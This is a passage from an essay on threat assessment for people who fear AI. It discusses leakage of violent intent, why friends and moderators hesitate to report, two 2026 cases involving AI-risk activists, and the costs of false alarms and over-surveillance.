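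Friends are in a better position than software to notice leakage. In *Lone Actor Terrorism and the Internet*, Gill (2024) found that 69% of the leakage he studied was spoken and only 18% was on social media. In 38% of cases nobody acted on it, and in another 10% the listener helped the attacker. Only 18% of cases ended with someone reporting the person and police making an arrest in time.

### Why do friends and family hesitate?

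Friends and relatives are often the first to suspect that someone is planning violence. *Community reporting of terrorist involvement during COVID-19* (Thomas, 2020) lists three reasons they may not report it: they are unsure what they have seen, they fear the consequences for themselves and the other person, or they don't know how. Distrust of the state can make all three worse. Earlier Australian research found that people who considered reporting did so mainly out of concern for the person. They saw going to the authorities as a last resort, and the only route they knew was a national security hotline.

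Thomas's British study found that most people would consider sharing such information. Eisenman, Weine and colleagues later interviewed 123 people in California and Illinois about the same question for *Community Reporting Thresholds* (2021). But people asked about reporting a friend may not act as they say they would.

Of the 180 attackers in the Secret Service's records, 125 had worried somebody, and in 76 of those cases someone told a person who could respond, such as a police officer, a teacher or a manager. So people had reported 42% of all the attackers, not far from the half assumed in the invented example. Those reports didn't prevent the attacks, but the study can't show how often reporting works, because it left out any attack that a report prevented.

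Some people might seek help sooner if they had an option other than calling the police. CNA's *Empowering Bystanders To Report Concerns About Violent Extremism* (2026) recommends advising worried friends and relatives on how to maintain the relationship, and referring them to mental health services and support groups. New South Wales, Australia, already runs such a service by telephone and online.

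Friends in a movement that fears AI may also hesitate to report someone because they share the person's anger at AI companies. But Stop AI's members reported Sam Kirchner even though they shared his fears.

### The two AI cases in hindsight

Daniel Moreno-Gama's earlier remarks look more revealing now than they did before the alleged events of April 2026. His remark about "Luigi-ing" executives would count as leakage if he meant it. Longview Investigations writes that his comment on how many people had excused Luigi Mangione "stands out now in a way that it didn't then". But Mangione had a cult following, so many harmless people were probably saying similar things.

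By the TRAP-18's rule, the remark about executives would have justified a conversation but not an arrest. Someone could have asked what he meant, whether he had a plan and whom he could talk to. An assessor might have found nothing else, since prosecutors describe weeks of planning, not months. PauseAI's moderators, Stop AI's moderators and the journalists each had only part of the information. Gathering information is meant to bring such parts together, but somebody has to make a report first.

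Stop AI had much stronger grounds for concern about Kirchner. His alleged threats would count as leakage, and the alleged assault on a colleague would count as novel aggression if it was his first. Even so, most of the non-attackers in Meloy's 2019 comparison had also shown novel aggression. Nobody has linked Kirchner to an attack since he disappeared, but that doesn't make the warning a mistake, because his colleagues had to decide on what they knew that day and nobody can tell whether the warning prevented anything.

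### What can other people reasonably do?

Nobody should report a person just for believing that AI will probably kill everyone, or for being furious with an AI company. A stated intention to hurt someone is a good reason to make a report, and so are signs of preparation, such as collecting executives' home addresses.

Moderators can ask the author of an ambiguous message what he meant. They should save a copy before deleting anything, because investigators may need it. Banning someone protects other members, but it also stops moderators from seeing what he writes. Before banning someone over an alarming message, they should decide whether to tell the police or the person threatened.

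A friend can ask someone directly whether he is thinking of hurting anybody, stay in touch, and help him see a doctor. If an attack seems close, the friend should call the emergency services. The friend doesn't need to be sure that the person is dangerous, because judging that is the assessors' job.

Journalists have a harder choice, because people with extreme views may talk only to reporters they trust not to call the police. An editor can decide in advance that reporters must pass on a serious threat to someone's life, and have them tell such sources about this rule. Some sources would then refuse to talk, and the public would learn less about them.

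The Secret Service advises employers to set up threat assessment programmes and get to know the local police. Half of the attacks it studied took place at businesses, often ones where the attacker had been an employee or customer. AI companies need to be especially careful about whom they assess, because many of their staff share the fear of AI. An employee who says the company's work could kill everyone is saying no more than Evan Hubinger has said in public. Security staff should look into threats, stalking and attempted break-ins, and leave arguments about safety to managers.

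### The costs of false alarms

Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues warn that overestimating risk can lead to surveillance, stigma, unjustified repression, and spending on programmes that may do harm. In the invented example, if police spent two hours on each of the 50,000 harmless people, the work would occupy about 50 officers for a year, during which they could not follow up real threats.

Each of those 50,000 people would also lose some privacy. Someone who learned that the police had a file on her because of a forecast she posted might stop posting or going to lawful protests. The Secret Service notes that the US Constitution protects some of the behaviour it lists.

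Distressed people may stop talking too. A student who can't sleep for fear of extinction might hide it from a counsellor if he thinks mentioning AI will get him reported to the police. He would then get no help, although he was never dangerous. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens among people who fear AI.

It could also make attackers harder to find, because threat assessment depends on people saying what they are thinking. In the invented example, friends and moderators reported five of the 10 attackers. If fear of the police had kept two of those five attackers from sharing their thoughts, seven of the 10 would have gone unnoticed instead of five.

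When a harmless person is mistakenly flagged as dangerous, the harm depends on the response. A private conversation with someone trained to recognize both danger and despair may even help him. A raid on his home, like the one in South Korea, could frighten him and everyone who hears about it into keeping quiet.
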